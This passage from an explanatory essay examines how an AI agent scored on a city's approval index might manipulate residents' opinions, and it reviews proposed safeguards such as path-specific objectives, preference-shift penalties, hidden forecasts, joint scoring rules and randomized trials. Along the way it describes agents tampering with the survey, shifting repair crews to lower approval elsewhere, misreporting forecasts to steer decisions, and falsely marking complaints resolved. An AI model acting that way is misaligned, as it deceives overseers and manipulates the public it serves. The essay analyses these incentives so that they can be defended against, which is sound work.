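In the second part, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on synthetic feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other from the reverse. They based the feedback on real survey results for each party. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five training runs for each model, the average difference was in the expected political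 direction.

Some of this divergence is probably chance, and the researchers didn't compare copies trained on the same mix of feedback to see how much. The 90% split is much more extreme than the split in present audiences. With weaker training, copies of the two models tested differed on only 3–4% of questions. In a test with a smaller model, giving both copies feedback from the whole population reduced their disagreement from 32% to 4%.

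The third part is a simulation of 5,000 users and four models. A simpler version shows when the models drift apart. Put two models at *x* and −*x* on a political scale from −1 to 1, with half the users at each end. Let α be how strongly users favor the model closer to them. The average position of the first model's users is then tanh(α*x*). Suppose each update moves a model a tenth of the way toward its users, while the developer's other training removes 5% of *x*. The model's next position is

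*x* + 0.1[tanh(α*x*) − *x*] − 0.05*x*.

When *x* is small, tanh(α*x*) is close to α*x*, so the models move apart only if α is above 1.5. At α = 2, they settle at about 0.52 and −0.52.

Törnberg and colleagues estimate from the human experiment that α could be anywhere from 1.03 to 4.03, depending on how large a difference people perceive between the models. The lowest value would bring the two models in this example back together, and the highest would push them far apart. The full simulation can also produce either outcome under plausible settings. It identifies the quantities that would determine whether AI models split along party lines, but doesn't predict that they will.

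The users in this simulation switch models, much as Mayor Curley's opponents left Boston, but they never change their minds. Each model still ends up with an audience that likes it better.

### Models and tastes that change together

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let people's preferences change as well. In their theory, a model generates several items at a time, users pick the one they like best, and the next version of the model trains on the picks. Meanwhile, users' tastes move toward what the model produces.

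A model trained only on users' picks can provably end up producing a single kind of item, with users' tastes fully adapted to it. Any kind can take over if it starts with a large enough share of the output and users' tastes already lean far enough toward it. The proof covers only starting points near such an outcome, but an example shows how a small lead can grow.

Suppose the city's newsletter runs articles for bus lanes and articles for parking. Let *p* be the share for bus lanes and *w* be readers' taste, from −1 for parking to 1 for bus lanes. If readers choose between two articles at a time, one version of the equations is

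*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ + *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ) tanh(*w*ₜ)

*w*ₜ₊₁ = 0.8*w*ₜ + 0.2(2*p*ₜ₊₁ − 1).

The upper equation works like the one for invented product details, except that the winner's advantage now depends on readers' tastes. In the lower one, their taste moves a fifth of the way toward what the newsletter has been publishing. If readers start out neutral and 55% of the first articles favor bus lanes, the share rises to 78% after ten rounds and 98% after 15. If the share starts at 45%, it falls to 2%. Whoever picks the first articles therefore determines what these readers come to want.

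Mixing in enough data that doesn't depend on users' picks prevents this. Wei and colleagues prove that the system then settles at the same point wherever it starts. In the newsletter example, an evenly split archive of articles would have to supply more than a third of the training data to bring the mix back to 50%. But one of the bounds in the general theory's proof would guarantee convergence in this example only if readers' picks made up less than 1% of the data, even if their tastes stayed fixed.

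The theory covers the complete loop, but it assumes how people's opinions respond to the model, which is the hardest part to measure. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions, so some movement toward the model is plausible. Nobody knows how fast a real public would move, or whether some people would move away from the model instead.

| Source | Does the system fit its audience? | Does it change its audience? | Does the changed audience alter the system? |
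|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Yes, with simulated people; real people confirmed the sales gain | Not studied | Not studied |
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, in simulation | Yes, in one simulated setting | Yes, within a simulated conversation |
| OpenAI | Yes, in the field | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes, with real people | Yes, with real people | Not studied |
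| Piccardi and colleagues | Not studied | Yes, in the field | Not studied |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Not studied | Yes, in the field | Possibly, through the accounts people follow |
| Li and colleagues | No sign of it in the field | Not studied | Not studied |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Yes, with synthetic feedback | Only its membership, in simulation | Yes, in simulation |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes, in theory | By assumption | Yes, in theory |

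Törnberg and colleagues propose an experiment to test one of the missing connections, whether people respond to differences that feedback has created between models. People would choose between the model trained on mostly Democratic feedback and the one trained on mostly Republican feedback, without knowing which was which. If Democrats and Republicans chose differently, it would show that people do respond to those differences. To test whether using a model also changes people's opinions, researchers would have to let people use their chosen model for some weeks, compare their views with those of a comparison group, and then retrain the model on their new feedback.

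## Ways to limit the incentive, and what each leaves

Nobody has measured the complete loop in a real public, so a city that uses such an agent has to choose its safeguards without knowing how strong the loop will be. Most of the safeguards researchers have proposed suit a forecasting or rating objective, and under a level objective some of them do nothing and others backfire.

### Smaller updates

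Smaller or penalized updates can calm a forecaster that overshoots, but they don't change what an agent gains by influencing people.

Suppose again that *m* free messages a week produce a reading of 50 + 4*m* − *m*²/2 percent, so an agent with a level objective does best with four. The city now subtracts from the agent's score 1.5 times the square of any change from last week's number of messages. Starting from zero, an agent that maximizes each week's score sends an average of 1 message in the first week, 1.75 in the second and 3.6 by the eighth. The penalty gives the city more time to notice a problem, but the agent still approaches four messages a week.

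*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies agents that maximize reward in an environment that responds to their policy. It proves that retraining with a suitable penalty settles on a stable policy if the environment isn't too sensitive. That policy may still be poor. In a small simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for an action rose with how often the agent chose it. The agent began by choosing its four actions equally often, which was already a stable policy, so retraining never changed it. A method that accounted for the environment's response found a better policy, but anticipating that response is the ability the city wants to restrain.

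### Raters the agent can't reach

An agent that optimizes its ratings can gain by changing its audience, because the same people rate its work. The city could instead ask 500 residents of a similar city, who never receive the agent's messages, to rate a random sample of its announcements and decisions each month. The agent would then gain nothing by making the residents it serves easier to please.

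An agent scored by outside raters can still change residents as a side effect, and can still gain from flattery or false claims that convince raters on a first reading. The raters may also lack local knowledge, such as which street is the only route to the hospital.

A level objective needs a different arrangement because it scores the agent on the reading itself. The city could use the agent in only some districts and score it on approval there minus approval in the other districts. The agent would then get no credit for events that affect everyone, such as a mild winter. It would still have an incentive to persuade residents or influence the survey, and it would gain an incentive to lower approval in the other districts. An agent that controls repair crews could do this by moving crews out of those districts.

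### Ignoring gains that come through changed opinion

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change how the agent's score treats its own influence. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers would struggle to define a good state for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. The designers draw a diagram of what causes what, then remove the arrows that lead from the agent's actions to the delicate part. In simplified form, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes

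*U*(*a*, *Z*_default),

where *U* is the total reward and *Z*_default is how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had followed some default behavior.

In one illustration, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it takes the long way and earns 1 point. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It can adapt to changes in the delicate part of the environment, here the person's position, but gains nothing by causing them.

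For the newsletter about parking and bus lanes, the slant depends heavily on the choice of default. Suppose readers naturally lean 0.1 toward bus lanes, and the newsletter adds 0.7 times its slant to that lean. A planner publishes the extreme slant of 1. A path-specific agent that treats the readers' lean as fixed at the default of 0.1 publishes a slant of 0.1. But if the city resets the default to readers' current views every month, the agent's slant drifts to 0.33, as it would under ordinary retraining.

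Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. As the default, they tried random recommendations, a simple rule for how tastes develop, and users' original tastes. All three slowed the change in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. The earlier remedy, moving learners between separate copies of the environment, did worse. It slowed learning and the change in tastes at first, but later made recommendations more accurate and changed tastes more.

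The path-specific recommenders still changed users, because these simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the changes it causes without being rewarded for them are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues think this may be reasonable for political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures, but they know of no way to prove it. They add that the method could fail if the content that most interests a person is also what radicalizes them.

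Experiments generally can't establish how much reward comes through each path over more than one time step, so designers must rely on a simulation or on further assumptions. The city would need a believable model of how opinion would have developed over months without the agent.

The method suits a rating objective. Under a level objective, the agent can raise its score only by changing opinion or by tampering with the survey. If the designers cut the path through opinion, the agent can only tamper, and if they cut both paths, it has no way to raise its score. They could try to cut the arrow from messages to opinion and keep the one from repairs to opinion, but residents learn about many repairs from messages.

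### Penalizing changes in preferences

A penalty can discourage side effects, whereas a path-specific objective neither encourages nor discourages them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on records of past users to predict how people's preferences would change under an undeployed recommender. They compare the predicted change with two developments they treat as safe: preferences staying as they were, and preferences developing as they would if the recommender showed random items.

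The penalized score adds up three ratings of the same recommendations. The table shows the results for simulated users when the researchers fully knew how those users' preferences worked.

| Preferences used for the rating | Short-term recommender, no penalty | Long-term recommender, no penalty | Long-term recommender, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
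| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the best ratings from the users it had changed, but before the change those users would have been indifferent to what it showed them. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalized system had a higher total, as expected, because the researchers trained it to maximize that total.

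A harder test used only the learned model of users, since a real company can't observe preferences directly. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the total for the unpenalized one, which manipulated people, at 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36. For the penalized one it estimated 15.15, close to the true 15.52.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which a long-term recommender would gain by shifting preferences, so their results don't show how common the problem is. They acknowledge that any list of safe changes will be incomplete. The penalty would discourage the city's agent from explaining why an old sewer is dangerous if the explanation made residents more willing to accept the closure.

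Under a level objective, a penalty on changed opinion can reduce the share of the rise that is genuine. In the earlier model of effort, opinion contributed 1 point to the reading and the instrument contributed 4, so 20% of the rise was genuine. If a penalty removes half of what the agent gains by changing opinion, opinion contributes only 0.5 points while the instrument still contributes 4, and the genuine share falls to 11%.

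### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecaster gains nothing by influencing the public if its score depends only on forecasts the public never sees. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding a small, random share of forecasts and having an automatic system score them once the outcomes are known. People read the other forecasts, but the forecaster gets no reward for those. It must make each forecast before it knows whether people will read it, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody did. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the same result with a diagram in which no path leads to the reward from the world where people read the forecast.

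The design removes the incentive to make a forecast come true, but published forecasts can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, publishing a forecast of 6 made it earn 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden forecasts.

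Whether this matters depends on what the city wants to know. If it wants advance warning of a collapse in approval, it can use a forecast that assumes nobody acts on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want forecasts of danger to be self-defeating. If the city instead wants residents to see next week's reading in advance, it needs a self-confirming forecast.

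Hiding one weekly forecast in ten would give the agent only about five scored forecasts a year. When a forecast is hidden, the city also couldn't ask a second system the same question, because the first forecaster could then predict the effects of the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids hiding real forecasts by having the agent imagine the hidden weeks in its planning model, so this method depends entirely on that model.

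This safeguard suits only a forecasting objective. An agent with a level objective would get its score from weeks when nobody received its messages, so it would have no reason to prefer one message to another.

### Competing forecasters

A forecaster can also influence an outcome through people who base decisions on its forecast. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care when a patient's predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% would trigger the care and turn out badly wrong, so the forecaster scores best by predicting exactly 70%, and the patient doesn't get the extra care.

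The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with the care and one without. But a single forecaster can still misreport one option to get the other chosen. Suppose a city wants approval to be above 50% next year. The true chance of that is 50% if the city repairs the sewer and 25% if it postpones the repair. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it reports both chances accurately, the city repairs the sewer and the expected score is −0.69. If it instead reports a 20% chance for repair, which is below the 25% for postponing, the city postpones. The expected score then improves to −0.56 because the result of postponing is easier to predict.

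Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters and score each by its own result minus the average result of the others. Postponing no longer helps the liar, since it makes the outcome equally easy for everyone to predict. Lying also becomes risky, because an honest rival can get the repair chosen if the city acts on the more favorable forecast for each option. The rival's result is then −0.69 and the liar's is −0.92, which gives the rival a score of 0.22.

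Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the city chooses its preferred option and the forecasters report honestly on it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that make forecasters compete in this way can guarantee this result. The forecasters have no incentive to lie about rejected options, but no strict incentive to be accurate about them either. The city could create one by sometimes choosing those options at random. It could also commit to choosing an option on which the forecasts disagree whenever there is one, but then even slight forecasting errors would make its choice arbitrary.

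In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, ordinary training made a model better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions, because it learned to influence the choice. Competitive training improved both kinds of accuracy and gave the decision-maker better results. It also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Hudson hasn't extended the theorem to forecasters with different information, though small differences between them did no harm in the simulation. Two forecasters built on the same language model might share a mistake, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal it.

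Joint scoring protects the city's decision, but it doesn't protect residents, who may react to the forecasts if the city publishes them. The theorem covers those reactions only if the city treats publication as one of the options. Honest forecasts also don't improve the city's aims. If the forecasters correctly predict that a month of flattering stories would raise approval more than a new sewer would, a city that cares only about the index will choose the stories.

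### Measuring what the agent changed

A record of past forecasts and readings may not show how much the agent influences people. If the agent always calculates its forecast from the same facts, such as the number of complaints, the forecast and the facts move together, and the record can't show which of them moved the reading. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that in general nobody can separate the two in this case. They describe three situations where a record of the forecasts is enough:

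- The forecasts include some random variation.
- The formula behind the forecasts is more complicated than the true relationship between facts and outcomes, for example a curve where the truth is a straight line.
- The forecasts come in steps, such as "high risk" and "low risk", so that nearly identical people on either side of a cutoff receive different ones.

Without random variation, the method also needs the effects of the facts and the forecast to be additive. The researchers tested all three situations by adding artificial effects to US census data on income. When none of the conditions held, using the old forecasts as an extra input made predictions under a new forecaster worse than leaving them out. When one held, the predictions were about as accurate as if the researchers had trained on data from the new forecaster.

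Random variation is the most dependable of the three, and a small amount was enough in these tests. If the agent drew a model at random for each resident and the city kept a record, the mixtures of models that Farina and Perdomo recommend for stability could supply this variation as a by-product. Random variation is also useful when the public's response changes over time. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that successive retrainings alone are then no longer enough to determine how strong the feedback is.

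### Three points from the survey

Suppose the city has 20 districts and randomly withholds the agent from 10 of them for 16 weeks. The official index rises 6 points where the agent operates and 2 points in the other 10, so the agent appears to have added 4 points. A separate survey firm asks the same question, and the agent can neither see its results nor affect how it chooses or questions people. On this survey, approval rises only 1 point more in the agent's districts than in the others. The remaining 3 points would have come from the agent's effect on how the official index measures approval.

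With 1,000 respondents a week, half of them in each group, comparing one week before with one week after would give the 4-point estimate a margin of error of about 9 points. The table instead averages 16 weeks before the trial and 16 weeks during it, and assumes the separate survey is just as large.

| Quantity | Estimate | Margin from sampling (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's effect on the official index | 4 points | 2.2 points |
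| Agent's effect on the separate survey | 1 point | 2.2 points |
| Effect through the instrument alone | 3 points | 3.1 points |

The agent clearly raised the index. But opinion may have improved by 3 points or fallen by 1, and the data don't quite rule out an instrument effect of zero. Reducing the last margin to one point would take nearly ten times as many answers.

Districts also change for local reasons, such as a school closing. If these changes typically differ by about 3 points, the margin on the first two estimates grows to about 3.4, and interviewing more residents could not bring it below about 2.6. The third estimate is affected much less because both surveys record the same local changes.

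Spillover can make the measured effect too small or too large. Residents of withheld districts may read the agent's announcements in the newspaper. If they experience a quarter of its effect on opinion, a measured difference of 1 point means a true effect of about 1.3 points. The agent may also move repair crews out of the withheld districts. If approval then rises by half a point in the agent's districts and falls by half a point in the withheld ones, the measured difference is again 1 point, but the city as a whole gains nothing. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues likewise assume that one person's forecast doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, and name this as a limitation. The city could look for spillover by comparing withheld districts that border the agent's districts with those that don't, though with only ten it would detect only a large effect.

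Even a perfect version of this trial couldn't separate the effect of persuasion from that of better services, because both raise approval on the separate survey. The city could randomize them separately, with five districts getting the agent's repairs, five its messages, five both and five neither. That would show how much each contributed, but not whether the messages were fair or whether the agent had chosen repairs that were useful or merely visible. To find that out, the city needs its own information, as a bank regulator does, so someone has to read the messages and inspect the roads.

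### What schools learned about separate tests

The separate survey is useful only while nothing depends on its results. If the city regularly kept whichever version of the agent did best on that survey, it could end up selecting versions that had found a way to influence the survey, much as population-based training did in simulation.

School testing has long had this problem. Texas used a state test to reward and punish schools, and scores on it rose substantially. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared those gains with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with much lower stakes. On its fourth-grade mathematics test, Texas pupils had improved more than pupils nationally, but by less than the state test suggested. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that another RAND team had celebrated the state's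 gains on the national test, so an independent measure didn't end the argument. The two tests may also differ in content, which could explain part of the gap.

Texas wasn't unusual, since *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable inflation of high-stakes scores in several states. Education Week (2011) reported a National Academies study in which the gains from school accountability shrank to about 0.08 standard deviations on outside tests, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes conditions is inadequate once the stakes are high. By the same reasoning, an approval survey's good record before the agent was deployed is weak evidence of its accuracy afterward.

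### Rewarding the services instead

The city could also drop the level objective and score the agent on the services themselves, such as how long a pothole stays open or how many drains are clear. It would keep the approval index for judging the whole program. The agent would then gain nothing by persuading residents or by changing who answers the survey.

Service targets can be gamed too. An agent could fill potholes so thinly that they reopen in the spring, or mark complaints as resolved when nobody has visited. The National Academies researchers worried that schools might raise their scores by pushing out weak students, which is worse than teaching to the test. But service results can be checked directly, for example by sending an inspector back to a random sample of streets six months later, whereas measuring opinions requires asking people for them. This advantage is smaller for services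 such as social work, where quality depends largely on how residents were treated.

Targets also draw effort away from whatever they leave out. If the city counts only potholes and drains, the agent has no incentive to keep a crew from blocking a shop's entrance for a week. Adding more targets helps, but somebody has to decide how many clear drains are worth one smooth road, and residents might weigh them differently. Measuring approval has the advantage of letting residents do that weighing themselves.

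When an agent's job is to change minds, as in a campaign against smoking, the city can still reward it for results, measured by something like tobacco sales or medical tests. The city can also set separate rules for what the agent's messages may claim.

The index would still be useful if approval fell even though every targeted service had improved. Officials could then ask residents what was missing and revise the targets. But if officials kept raising the weight of whichever services correlated with higher approval, they would gradually turn the score back into a level objective. An agent that planned far enough ahead could gain by influencing those revisions. This would be harder if revisions were infrequent and decided by people who had also seen the inspectors' reports, but a bad target would then stay in place for longer.
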